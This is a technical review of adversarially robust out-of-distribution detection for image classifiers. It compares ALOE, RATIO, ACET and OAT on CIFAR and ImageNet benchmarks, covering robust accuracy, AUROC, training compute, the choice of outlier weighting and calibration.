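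The gap between outlier exposure and ADV is harder to interpret because ADV both perturbs the inliers and drops the outliers. On the traffic signs, these two changes together make the detector slightly worse. Outlier exposure already resists the attack fairly well there without adversarial training, and perturbing the outliers adds only 0.6 points to AOE's result.

Training on unperturbed outliers probably helps against an attack that perturbs them partly because it lowers the network's confidence on outliers before the attack. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images and outliers, AOE had an AUROC of 97.76%, compared with 87.23% for ADV, so an attacker has a wider gap to close against AOE. Adversarial training on inliers may also make the network less sensitive to small changes, including those to outliers, but the ablation can't show this because it has no results for attacks on inliers or outliers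 alone.

Perturbing the outliers lowers FPR95 much more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 under attack, ADV accepted 98.44% of the outliers, AOE 88.91% and ALOE 53.99%. ADV's AUROC of 66.73% is well above chance, but the detector is almost useless at the FPR95 threshold. On CIFAR-100, perturbing the outliers reduced FPR95 only from 95.79% to 92.01%.

The benefit also depends on the test outliers. On CIFAR-10, perturbing the auxiliary outliers raised the AUROC under attack for all six sets, by between 8 and 21 points:

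| Test outliers | AOE | ALOE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 71.22 | 92.65 | 21.43 |
| Places | 72.52 | 88.05 | 15.53 |
| House numbers | 78.57 | 91.74 | 13.17 |
| iSUN scenes | 81.09 | 90.49 | 9.40 |
| Shrunk scenes | 81.96 | 91.32 | 9.36 |
| Cropped scenes | 84.96 | 93.30 | 8.34 |

The two sets on which AOE did worst improved the most, so ALOE's results vary less than AOE's across kinds of outliers. On CIFAR-100, all six sets also improved, but the AUROC for iSUN scenes reached only 51.36%, hardly better than guessing.

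### The missing comparison

Chen and colleagues didn't test a network trained with only the outliers perturbed. Their ablation covers the other three combinations, which perturb neither the inliers nor the outliers (outlier exposure), only the inliers (AOE), or both (ALOE). Their published code has an option to perturb only the inliers, but none of the training commands it lists perturbs only the outliers.

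Without this case, the gains can't be divided cleanly between the two attacks, because the gain from each may depend on which is added first. On CIFAR-10, perturbing the outliers adds 13 points when the network already trains on perturbed inliers. If a network trained on perturbed outliers and unperturbed inliers had reached 60%, perturbing the outliers first would have added 35 points, and then perturbing the inliers would have added 31 rather than 53.

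The closest evidence is the example with points in a plane by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, where the network trained with attacks on outliers alone didn't resist attacks on inliers. A CIFAR-10 network trained that way would probably do badly in a test with attacks on both, although we can't tell from a two-dimensional example how badly.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for perturbing the outliers. Their argument uses a bound on how well a detector generalizes from auxiliary to test outliers. If training leaves the auxiliary outliers unperturbed, the bound covers only unperturbed test outliers.

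### ODIN and the headline gain

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC improvement of 58.4 points on CIFAR-10. This figure compares two detectors that use ODIN instead of plain confidence, so it doesn't come from the table above.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a large temperature before the softmax and changes the image slightly to raise its highest softmax probability. This change to the image tends to raise the scores of inliers more than those of outliers, which makes them easier to separate.

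ODIN is applied to a trained network, so it is easy to add to ALOE. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the image change separately for each set of test outliers, using 1,000 images from that set. Chen and colleagues assumed no knowledge of the test outliers, so they fixed the temperature at 1,000 and chose the size of the change using random noise. For CIFAR-10, that size was 0.0014, about a third of the attacker's radius of 1/255.

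The AUROC figures under attack show where the 58.4 points come from:

| Detector on CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | ALOE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 25.13 | 91.26 | 66.13 |
| ODIN | 34.29 | 92.69 | 58.40 |

The difference between the two networks is even larger when the score is confidence instead of ODIN, because ODIN helps outlier exposure by 9 points and ALOE by only 1.4. Removing ODIN also widens the difference on CIFAR-100, from the reported improvement of 46.59 points (66.61% versus 20.02%) to 58.26 points.

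The choice of baseline accounts for more of the headline gain. Outlier exposure has no defence against perturbations, so the 58.4 points include the full effect of adversarial training, most of which existed before ALOE. The 13-point gap between AOE and ALOE measures what ALOE's attack on the outliers contributes.

The ODIN results also come from a weaker test. The attack targets the ordinary softmax output without accounting for ODIN's temperature or its change to the image, and Chen and colleagues call it indirect and grey-box in an early version of the paper.

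A short calculation shows why this matters. When the temperature $T$ is much larger than the logits, $e^{f_k/T}$ is close to $1 + f_k/T$, and the highest softmax probability becomes approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max} - \bar{f}}{T}\right),$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the highest logit and $\bar{f}$ is the average of all $K$ logits. Apart from the change to the image, ODIN at a temperature of 1,000 therefore ranks images by how far the highest logit is above the average. The test attack on outliers lowers the entropy of the ordinary softmax, and once one class has nearly all of the probability, there is almost no entropy left to remove. Raising the highest logit further would still increase ODIN's score, but the attack has no incentive to do so.

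An attack on ODIN's own score would probably lower both the 92.69% and the 34.29%. The 91.26% for ALOE with plain confidence is more reliable, since the attack used there at least targets the softmax output that the detector uses.

### Accuracy on the original task

A joint method also has to keep the classifier accurate. The table gives, in percent, its accuracy on unperturbed images and its robust accuracy under a ten-step attack on the label at 1/255.

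| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.08 | 25.38 | 75.26 | 7.29 | 99.33 | 88.47 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.59 | 28.94 | 74.45 | 7.84 | 99.38 | 83.99 |
| ADV | 92.97 | 84.81 | 70.58 | 54.58 | 99.23 | 97.13 |
| AOE | 93.35 | 78.60 | 72.56 | 52.96 | 98.82 | 94.14 |
| ALOE | 93.89 | 84.02 | 71.62 | 55.97 | 98.91 | 94.58 |

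Compared with ordinary training, ALOE lowers clean accuracy by 0.19 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.64 points on CIFAR-100. It raises robust accuracy from 25.38% to 84.02% on CIFAR-10 and from 7.29% to 55.97% on CIFAR-100. The model can still misclassify about one CIFAR-10 image in six under perturbations within the radius.

Nearly all of ALOE's robust accuracy comes from the inlier term, because ADV achieves about the same without any outliers. ALOE's clean accuracy is about one point higher than ADV's on both CIFAR datasets, so the outlier term doesn't seem to reduce accuracy there. It does on the traffic signs, where ADV recognises 97.13% of the attacked signs and ALOE recognises 94.58%.

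On CIFAR-10, ALOE also detects anomalies among unattacked images almost as well as outlier exposure does, with an AUROC of 98.34% compared with 98.54%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC falls from 87.73% with outlier exposure to 83.72% with ALOE. Much of the rise in missed anomalies on CIFAR-100 comes from images of house numbers. With a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, the detector accepts 59.92% of these images after outlier exposure and 76.54% after ALOE.

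### How far the results can be trusted

Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once, with a fixed random seed, so their tables don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. An accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.24 points from the limited number of test images alone. The 0.19-point loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 could therefore be due to chance, and so could the 0.6-point difference in AUROC between ALOE and AOE on the traffic signs. The 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 is much less likely to be due to chance, since results improved on all six outlier sets. However, all six comparisons involve the same two networks, so they aren't six independent repetitions.

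Many attacks also still succeed against ALOE. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rises from 5.47% without an attack to 53.99% with one, so the detector accepts more than half of the perturbed outliers when its threshold accepts 95% of the perturbed inliers. On CIFAR-100 it accepts 92.01% of them, which leaves little practical protection at that threshold. ODIN lowers the two rates under attack to 41.59% and 88.50%, but only against the indirect attack.

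On CIFAR-10, a different threshold would lower ALOE's error rate under attack. Chen and colleagues also report the lowest error rate that any threshold achieves when inliers and outliers count equally, which is 14.19% for ALOE under attack. The threshold used for FPR95 gives 29.5%, the average of 5% false alarms and 53.99% missed anomalies. A minority of perturbed inliers with very low confidence evidently forces that threshold down, and a defender who rejected more of them would catch many more outliers. For outlier exposure, the lowest error rate under attack is 50%, the same as accepting or rejecting everything. These are best cases, because finding the ideal threshold requires knowing how the attacked scores are distributed.

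The small radius is ALOE's most serious restriction. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* criticises 1/255 as too small because CIFAR-10 images still look essentially the same to a person at 8/255. Chen and colleagues tested radii up to 4/255, where ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 75.52%. In later re-tests at 8/255, its AUROC fell below chance when both inliers and outliers were attacked.

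## RATIO: a larger radius for outliers than for inliers

Unlike ALOE, RATIO uses different perturbation radii for inliers and outliers, measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. On CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues trained one version with an inlier radius of 0.25 and another with 0.5, both with an outlier radius of 1.0. ALOE's perturbations have an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.22, so RATIO's smaller inlier radius is about the same size and its outlier radius is more than four times as large.

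### Combining adversarial training with ACET

RATIO takes its inlier loss from adversarial training and its outlier loss from ACET, in a version that differs from the original in several ways:

| | Original ACET | ACET as used in RATIO |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary outliers | Smoothed noise | Photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images |
| Outlier loss | Logarithm of the highest class probability | Cross-entropy to the uniform distribution |
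| Norm and radius | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | $\ell_2$, 1.0 |
| Attack steps in training | 40 | 20, rising to 40 |

The change in outliers probably matters more than the change in loss. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random values, then blurred them all. A network can recognise such images by simple statistics, but a photograph of an unfamiliar object shares colours, edges and textures with the inliers. Augustin and colleagues say the task is substantially harder with photographs.

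It is also closer to the task a detector faces in use. The original ACET separated CIFAR-10 images from perturbed noise almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%. Its AUROC against unperturbed CIFAR-100 photographs was 85.2%, about the same as a normally trained network's 85.6%.

### The training recipe

For CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 220 epochs, with 128 inliers and 128 auxiliary outliers in each update. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after epochs 100, 150 and 200. They also randomly altered the training images, for example by shifting colours and blanking out squares.

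The two attacks have these settings:

| | Inliers | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ radius | 0.25 or 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Steps | 7 | 20, rising to 40 |
| Step size | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Quantity the attack raises | Logit margin | Cross-entropy to the uniform distribution |
| Loss for the weight update | Cross-entropy to the true label | Cross-entropy to the uniform distribution |

In the $\ell_2$ norm, each PGD step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of moving every colour value by the same amount. If the perturbation becomes longer than the radius, the projection shortens it without changing its direction. RATIO also adds momentum from earlier steps, and its inlier attack returns the worst point it found, which may not be the last one.

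The inlier attack doesn't raise the loss that the network trains on. It raises the logit margin

$$\max_{i\neq y} f_i(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta),$$

which is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the true class $y$ and becomes positive when the classifier makes a mistake. The weight update then uses the ordinary cross-entropy at the point that the attack found. This looks inconsistent, but Augustin and colleagues found that with only seven steps, raising the margin led to a higher cross-entropy than raising the cross-entropy directly.

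A likely reason is that the gradient of the cross-entropy, $\sum_{k\neq y} p_k(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y)$, pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their current probabilities, and a short attack may have too few steps for that. The gradient of the margin pushes only towards the most probable wrong class.

### What the larger outlier radius costs

The attack needs more steps to search a larger ball, and the number of steps determines most of the training compute. The table gives the number of forward-and-backward passes for one inlier and, if the method uses outliers, one outlier. Each image takes one pass per attack step and one for the weight update.

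| Training | Inlier passes | Outlier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outlier exposure | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| ACET | 1 | 21–41 | 22–42 |
| RATIO | 8 | 21–41 | 29–49 |

RATIO therefore needs roughly 15 to 25 times as many passes as outlier exposure and four to six times as many as adversarial training on inliers. The outlier attack accounts for 70% to 80% of them. Over 220 epochs of 50,000 inliers, RATIO needs 320 to 540 million passes. ALOE needs about 45 million by the same count, because its attacks take two steps and it trains for 100 epochs. The two methods also use different networks, so the ratio of their computing times may differ from the ratio of their passes.

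None of this affects the finished classifier, which runs as fast as an ordinary one.

### Why ACET alone was unstable

ACET does not perturb the inliers, and Augustin and colleagues had great trouble training it on photographs. Twenty attack steps were often too few to get close to the maximum of the outlier loss, and the network gradually became less robust during training.

The researchers responded by adding five steps at each drop in the learning rate, up to 40. Even so, the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 repeatedly ended up with an average confidence close to 0.1 on test images. That is the minimum for ten classes, so the network was giving nearly uniform predictions to the images it was supposed to recognise, which are of little use to a detector. The researchers switched to the smaller ResNet-18, which trained without problems in 100 epochs. On CIFAR-100, neither network trained successfully,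 even with different attack schedules and data augmentation.

RATIO trained reliably in the settings where ACET had failed, with the same outlier loss and the larger network. The only addition was the attack on inliers. Augustin and colleagues say this attack seems to stabilise training but don't explain how.

ACET may give the network a shortcut. It perturbs every outlier and no inlier during training, so the network can reduce both losses by recognising traces of the attack instead of the content of the image. An attack that leaves fewer traces would then be better, but PGD cannot optimise for that. Perturbing the inliers as well removes the shortcut. The shortcut could explain why ACET's attack lost its strength, but not why the confidence also collapsed on unperturbed test images.

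### Results on CIFAR-10

Augustin and colleagues tested their networks with much stronger attacks than those used in training. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. Three follow gradients, with 100 steps and five restarts each, and the fourth only queries the network's outputs, up to 5,000 times per image. For detection, they used a 100-step attack with five restarts to maximise the network's confidence on each outlier, the same score the detector uses. They left the inliers unperturbed, so this detection test is easier than ALOE's two-sided test.

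The numbers after the method names are the inlier radii, and all values are percentages.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.5 | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outliers attacked at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| ACET (ResNet-18) | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial training, 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 |
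| Adversarial training, 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 |

Augustin and colleagues recommend RATIO-0.25. It classifies attacked inliers as well as adversarial training at 0.5 does, with clean accuracy 2.7 points higher, and it detects attacked outliers slightly better than ACET. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points lower than that of ordinary training. RATIO-0.5 uses a larger inlier radius, which raises robust accuracy by another 2.8 points, lowers clean accuracy by another 2.4 points, and barely changes detection.

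The average of 84.3% covers six sets of test outliers, two of which are noise. RATIO-0.25 reaches 99.8% on uniform noise and 89.4% on smoothed noise. On the four sets of photographs, it averages 79.2%:

| Test outliers, attacked at 1.0 | Adversarial training, 0.5 | ACET | RATIO, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms | 52.8 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| House numbers | 62.0 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| ImageNet images | 51.1 | 72.8 | 73.5 |
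| CIFAR-100 | 48.5 | 69.9 | 73.0 |

The outliers from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (with the CIFAR-10 classes removed) resemble the inliers most. On these datasets, a perturbed outlier still ranks above an ordinary inlier in more than a quarter of comparisons.

### CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, RATIO's average AUROC under attack is about 55%, which is well above the 14.6% of outlier exposure but close to chance. The individual sets of outliers look worse than this average suggests:

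| Test outliers, attacked at 1.0 | Adversarial training, 0.5 | RATIO, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.3 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet images | 31.3 | 34.1 |
| House numbers | 30.2 | 41.4 |
| Classrooms | 30.0 | 58.9 |
| Smoothed noise | 32.6 | 68.3 |
| Uniform noise | 27.9 | 99.2 |

The average is above 50% only because it includes noise. On photographs alone it is 41%, and only the classroom images score above chance. For the outliers closest to the inliers, adding a compute-heavy attack on the auxiliary outliers gained only three or four points over adversarial training on inliers alone. RATIO-0.5 also lowered clean accuracy from 81.5% to 69.2%, and RATIO-0.25 lowered it to 74.4%.

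Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad animal classes, such as dog, frog and crab. Its images measure 224 by 224 pixels instead of 32 by 32, and Augustin and colleagues multiplied all radii by seven, to 1.75 or 3.5 for inliers and 7.0 for outliers. They used the remaining ImageNet classes as auxiliary outliers.

The researchers changed training in two ways for the larger images. They limited the outlier attack to ten steps to save computing time. They also added a loss on unperturbed inliers because RATIO's clean accuracy had dropped unexpectedly. Each update then used 128 clean inliers, 128 perturbed inliers and 128 perturbed outliers. Adversarial training used the same mixture of clean and perturbed inliers.

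| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 3.5 | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outliers attacked at 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6 | 0.0 | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 97.2 | 0.0 | 98.9 | 1.8 |
| ACET | 96.2 | 6.2 | 97.7 | 87.5 |
| Adversarial training, 1.75 | 95.5 | 36.7 | 86.5 | 16.3 |
| Adversarial training, 3.5 | 93.5 | 47.7 | 84.3 | 37.5 |
| RATIO, 1.75 | 95.5 | 43.0 | 97.8 | 90.6 |
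| RATIO, 3.5 | 93.9 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 90.9 |

RATIO's detection results are much better here than on CIFAR-100, probably because the task is easier. It has nine classes instead of a hundred. All nine are animals, while the test outliers are flowers, food, aircraft, cars and noise. The network was also trained on ImageNet's remaining classes, which include objects similar to these outliers. The exact AUROC under attack is a little uncertain, because the separate results for the five sets average about 94%, not 91%.

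The robust accuracies are all multiples of 1/512, which suggests that they come from 512 images, although Augustin and colleagues write that they used the full test set. With 512 images, each accuracy would have a standard error of about two points, so the 1.5-point lead of RATIO-3.5 over adversarial training could easily be due to chance.

### Does each loss help the other?

The most surprising claim about RATIO is that each of its two losses helps with the other's task. Training on perturbed outliers is supposed to make the classifier more accurate on perturbed inliers, and training on perturbed inliers to improve the detection of perturbed outliers.

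For the benefit to inliers, the natural comparison is with adversarial training at the same inlier radius. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack gives these robust accuracies:

| Training | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 0.25 | 65.0 | 20.8 | 14.3 |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 70.5 | 34.2 | 29.2 |
| Adversarial training, 0.5 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 30.6 |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 73.3 | 44.1 | 37.7 |

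RATIO is ahead in every column. The baseline isn't weak, since it beat a publicly available network trained at the same radius of 0.5. Augustin and colleagues also tried TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises the difference between the predictions before and after a perturbation. Their better TRADES network reached 71.0% at a radius of 0.5, 2.3 points below RATIO-0.5.

Augustin and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the outlier loss suppresses spurious features, patterns that change the prediction without depicting any part of the class. An attack on an outlier works by adding such patterns, and a network that has learned to ignore them on outliers may also ignore them on inliers.

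ACET provides good evidence for this. It never trains on perturbed inliers, yet it classifies 52.3% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while outlier exposure classifies none correctly. Both methods use the same outliers and the same uniform target, so the robustness must come largely from perturbing the outliers. ACET's smaller network is an unlikely cause, because an ordinary small network is not robust in this way. However, the effect varies a lot between datasets, and on Restricted ImageNet ACET classifies only 6.2% of the attacked images correctly.

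The original ACET also showed an early sign of this. When Hein and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 test images to cause mistakes, the average confidence was 100% for a normally trained network and 63% for ACET, which had perturbed only noise images during training. The lower confidence shows that the outlier loss also affects predictions near the inliers, although the predicted labels were still wrong.

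The other explanation is that RATIO effectively has a larger training set. Adversarial training tends to overfit, so robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines. Both of RATIO's losses train the classifier to keep its prediction constant within a ball around each image, and the outliers provide many more images for this. In 220 epochs, adversarial training uses the same 50,000 photographs 220 times, while RATIO also uses up to 11 million others. In line with this explanation, RATIO's robust accuracy peaked at the end of training.

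The larger outlier radius is a third possible explanation for RATIO's lead. RATIO trains against outlier perturbations of up to 1.0, and its lead is greatest for test perturbations well beyond the inlier radius. At a test radius of 1.0, RATIO-0.25 gains 13 points over adversarial training at 0.25, but simply doubling the inlier radius gains 17. Augustin and colleagues used an outlier radius of 1.0 in all their CIFAR-10 runs, so their results can't separate the effect of the outliers from that of the larger perturbations.

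Early stopping is a smaller concern. The researchers chose when to stop training by measuring robust accuracy on the test set with a seven-step attack. This makes the robust accuracies somewhat too high, but it probably doesn't explain RATIO's lead, because adversarial training gains more from choosing the best stopping point, as its robustness peaks early and then declines.

The evidence that the inlier loss helps detection is weaker. RATIO-0.25 beats ACET by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, but it used a ResNet-50 trained for 220 epochs, while ACET used a ResNet-18 trained for 100. On the ImageNet images the difference is 0.7 points, about the size of the sampling error for 1,024 test images. On house numbers, where both methods used the same network, RATIO's 1.5-point lead comes entirely from one set of noise images. Restricted ImageNet gives the best comparison, because both methods used a ResNet-50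 there. RATIO-1.75 leads by 2.8 to 3.9 points on all four sets of photographs, though its batches also contained twice as many inliers as outliers.

A stronger argument that the inlier attack helps detection may be that it made training possible. There is no working ACET network on CIFAR-100 to compare with.

### Extra images or uniform labels?

In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) studied why training on outliers helps on inliers. Their method, out-of-distribution data augmented training (OAT), uses almost the same objective as RATIO, and they describe the two as practically identical. However, they wanted better classification and didn't measure detection.

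Their theory gives the idea of spurious features a mathematical form. A classifier with two classes adds up one robust feature, which is strongly tied to the class, and many weak features that an attacker can easily shift. On outliers the robust feature is absent and averages zero, but the weak features occur just as they do on inliers. Let $\eta$ be the average strength of a weak feature and $a$ the amount by which the attack can shift it. If every outlier has the target 50/50, the expected gradient is about

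$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta + a) \;\text{ for the weight of a weak feature,}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}a \;\text{ for the weight of the robust one.}$$

Training shrinks both weights, but the weight on the weak feature shrinks faster, so the classifier comes to depend more on the robust feature. The inlier loss has to keep the robust feature's weight from disappearing too. The result depends on the assumption that outliers and inliers share their weak features, and the theory can't determine which pairs of datasets satisfy it.

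The comparison with adversarial training was fairer than the comparison with RATIO. Each OAT update used 64 inliers and 64 outliers, while each baseline update used 128 inliers, so both processed the same number of images. Inliers and outliers also had the same perturbation radius, which was 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ in most tests, so larger outlier perturbations can't explain any gain. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

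| Inliers | PGD, without outliers | PGD, with outliers | AutoAttack, without outliers | AutoAttack, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.92 | 56.77 | 48.29 | 49.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.66 | 30.02 | 22.76 | 25.36 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 48.77 | 59.03 | 48.34 | 53.83 |

Outliers helped in every case, but on CIFAR-10 a gain of 6.9 points under PGD shrank to 1.7 under AutoAttack, so most of the apparent improvement there was resistance to one kind of attack. Lee, Park and colleagues suggest that outliers contain few of the features that more selective attacks exploit. RATIO's gains of 2.9 and 5.5 points at a radius of 0.5 were measured under AutoAttack, so they don't have this weakness. But both RATIO's and OAT's results come from checkpoints chosen on the test set.

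Outliers improved robustness even when they looked nothing like the inliers. Images of *The Simpsons* characters, house numbers and fashion products each raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points under a 20-step PGD attack, and by about one point under a stronger attack on the logit margin. A network can learn little about what a dog or a truck looks like from such images, so these gains support the idea that the benefit comes from shared spurious features.

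Even so, the baseline was trained on no extra images, and extra images can help even without uniform labels. The top network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, although it is also very large.

Lee, Park and colleagues came closest to separating the two effects by using pseudo-labelled images. These photographs resemble the CIFAR-10 classes, and another classifier supplied their labels. The baseline's batches held 64 CIFAR-10 images and 64 pseudo-labelled ones. Replacing half of the pseudo-labelled images with outliers that had uniform labels improved robust accuracy under PGD, even when the supply of pseudo-labelled images was large. Adding outliers to a leading method that relied on pseudo-labels also improved its result under AutoAttack.

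The first of these tests kept the number of extra images per batch the same, so uniform-label outliers must offer something that more pseudo-labelled images don't. The benefit may not come from the uniform label, however, because the images changed along with the labels. Lee, Park and colleagues suspect that the outliers helped partly by counteracting wrong pseudo-labels, which RATIO doesn't have.

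A cleaner test would be to train two networks on the same perturbed outliers, one to give uniform predictions and the other only to keep its predictions constant under perturbation. If both became equally accurate on attacked inliers, the extra images would explain RATIO's gain in robust accuracy, and the uniform target would matter only for detection.

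## Balancing the inlier loss and the outlier loss

The outlier weight λ matters most for images that could be either inliers or outliers, because the two losses favour different predictions for them. Such images are common when CIFAR-10 supplies the inliers and 80 Million Tiny Images the outliers. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of Tiny Images, which also contains many unlabelled photographs of dogs and trucks. The network may therefore train on one photograph of a dog with the label "dog" and on a very similar one with a uniform target.

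### λ as the ratio of outliers to inliers

Augustin and colleagues interpret λ as the probability of an outlier at test time divided by the probability of an inlier. For example, if one test image in three is an outlier, λ is 0.5. The best prediction for an ambiguous image depends on λ.

Suppose that inliers have density $q_{\text{in}}$ and outliers density $q_{\text{out}}$ at some image, and that every inlier there belongs to class $y$. Without perturbations, the image contributes

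$$-\,q_{\text{in}}\log p_y \;-\; \lambda\, q_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

to the joint objective. Apart from a constant factor, this is a cross-entropy whose target mixes the label $y$ with the uniform distribution, and it is smallest when the prediction equals that target. Writing $r = \lambda q_{\text{out}}/q_{\text{in}}$, the best prediction gives the true class

$$p_y = \frac{1 + r/K}{1 + r}.$$

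Where the two densities are equal, $r = \lambda$ and the true class gets $(1+\lambda/K)/(1+\lambda)$:

| λ | Confidence with 10 classes | Confidence with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

With ten classes and a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts an image if $r$ is below 1.25. At λ = 0.5, it accepts images where outliers are less than 2.5 times as dense as inliers. At λ = 2, that limit drops to 0.625 times. Raising λ therefore lowers the risk of missed anomalies but increases the risk of false alarms. It may also reduce classification accuracy, because the true class has only a small lead on ambiguous inliers.

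Changing λ raises or lowers the confidence but doesn't change the order of these images, because for any λ the confidence falls as outliers become denser relative to inliers. A network that learned the ideal predictions would thus have the same AUROC at every λ (as long as the classes didn't overlap), and a new threshold could undo any change in λ. Real networks only approximate the ideal predictions, so λ can still affect AUROC by changing what they learn, though only experiments can show by how much.

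Attacks make the conflict more common, because it then arises at every point that an attacker can reach from both an inlier and an outlier, even if no natural image lies there. The detector assigns such a point a single confidence, so one of the two attacks must succeed whatever the value of λ. For example, with ten classes, a threshold of 0.5, and an inlier and outlier that are equally common, the outlier attack succeeds at λ = 1 and the inlier attack at λ = 2.

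In practice, λ has mostly been a tuning weight rather than the ratio of outliers to inliers. If it were that ratio, it would be about 0.01 for a system that receives one outlier in every hundred images. ALOE and RATIO use much larger values. Chen and colleagues define their detection problem with equally many inliers and outliers, which would correspond to λ = 1, but they train with 0.5.

### How much a single image counts

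The effect of λ also depends on the batch sizes and on how the code combines the losses. ALOE's batches contain 64 inliers and 128 outliers. If the code averages the loss over each group, each inlier has weight 1/64 and each outlier 0.5/128, so one outlier counts a quarter as much as one inlier. If the code instead sums the losses over all images, one outlier counts half as much as one inlier, and the two groups have equal total weight because there are twice as many outliers.

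| Setting | One outlier relative to one inlier | All outliers relative to all inliers |
|---|---|---|
| ALOE, λ = 0.5, separate averages | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| ALOE, λ = 0.5, one sum | 0.5 | 1 |
| RATIO, λ = 1, either way | 1 | 1 |

The last column determines the mixture. If ALOE took a single sum of the losses over all 192 images, it would behave as if λ were 1, and its best confidence at equal density would be 0.55 instead of 0.70. A single average over all the images would have the same effect, apart from changing the overall scale of the loss.

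Chen and colleagues write both losses as expectations, which suggests separate averages, but their published training commands don't specify the averaging. In contrast, pytorch-ood's implementation of outlier exposure (*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.oe*) computes a loss for every image in a joint batch and then takes one average or sum. Someone who copied λ = 0.5 and ALOE's batch sizes into such code would unknowingly double the weight of the outliers.

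RATIO avoids this problem by training on a distribution that Augustin and colleagues describe as half inliers and half outliers. They don't state a value for λ, but this split implies λ = 1.

Neither the ALOE paper nor the RATIO paper reports a sweep over λ, so their results can't show whether 0.5 or 1 is close to the best value, or how much of the difference between the two methods comes from this choice.

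### Confidence after joint training

The mixture calculation predicts that a jointly trained network will be too unsure about inliers that resemble outliers. Augustin and colleagues found this effect when they measured calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the images it classifies with 70% confidence.

They used the expected calibration error, which sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the two quantities in each bin $B_m$:

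$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here acc is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf is the average confidence of all predictions in the bin. If a network had 70% confidence on every image and was right on 95% of them, its calibration error would be 25%.

The researchers then corrected each network with a softmax temperature, which ODIN also uses. A temperature below 1 makes predictions more confident, and one above 1 makes them less so. They chose the temperature on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 images that resemble CIFAR-10. The calibration errors below are percentages, measured on the same set.

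| Training | Error before | Best temperature | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 1.61 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training, 0.25 | 4.3 | 1.39 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial training, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.11 | 1.0 |
| ACET | 31.5 | 0.35 | 6.7 |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 26.1 | 0.43 | 4.6 |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 25.0 | 0.41 | 5.7 |

Networks from ordinary and adversarial training need a temperature above 1, which means they are overconfident. Both RATIO networks are strongly underconfident and need a temperature of about 0.4, which is a large correction. If a ten-class network gives one class 60% and divides the rest equally, a temperature of 0.43 raises the 60% to 98%. After temperature scaling, the RATIO networks still had a calibration error of just under 3% on the CIFAR-10 test set.

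The outlier loss is the likely cause. Outlier exposure also had an error of 14.1% before the correction, even though it doesn't perturb images. On house numbers, which a network can easily tell apart from the auxiliary photographs, the RATIO networks had errors of only 1.2% and 3.3%. This fits the calculation, in which only images that could be outliers should receive mixed predictions.

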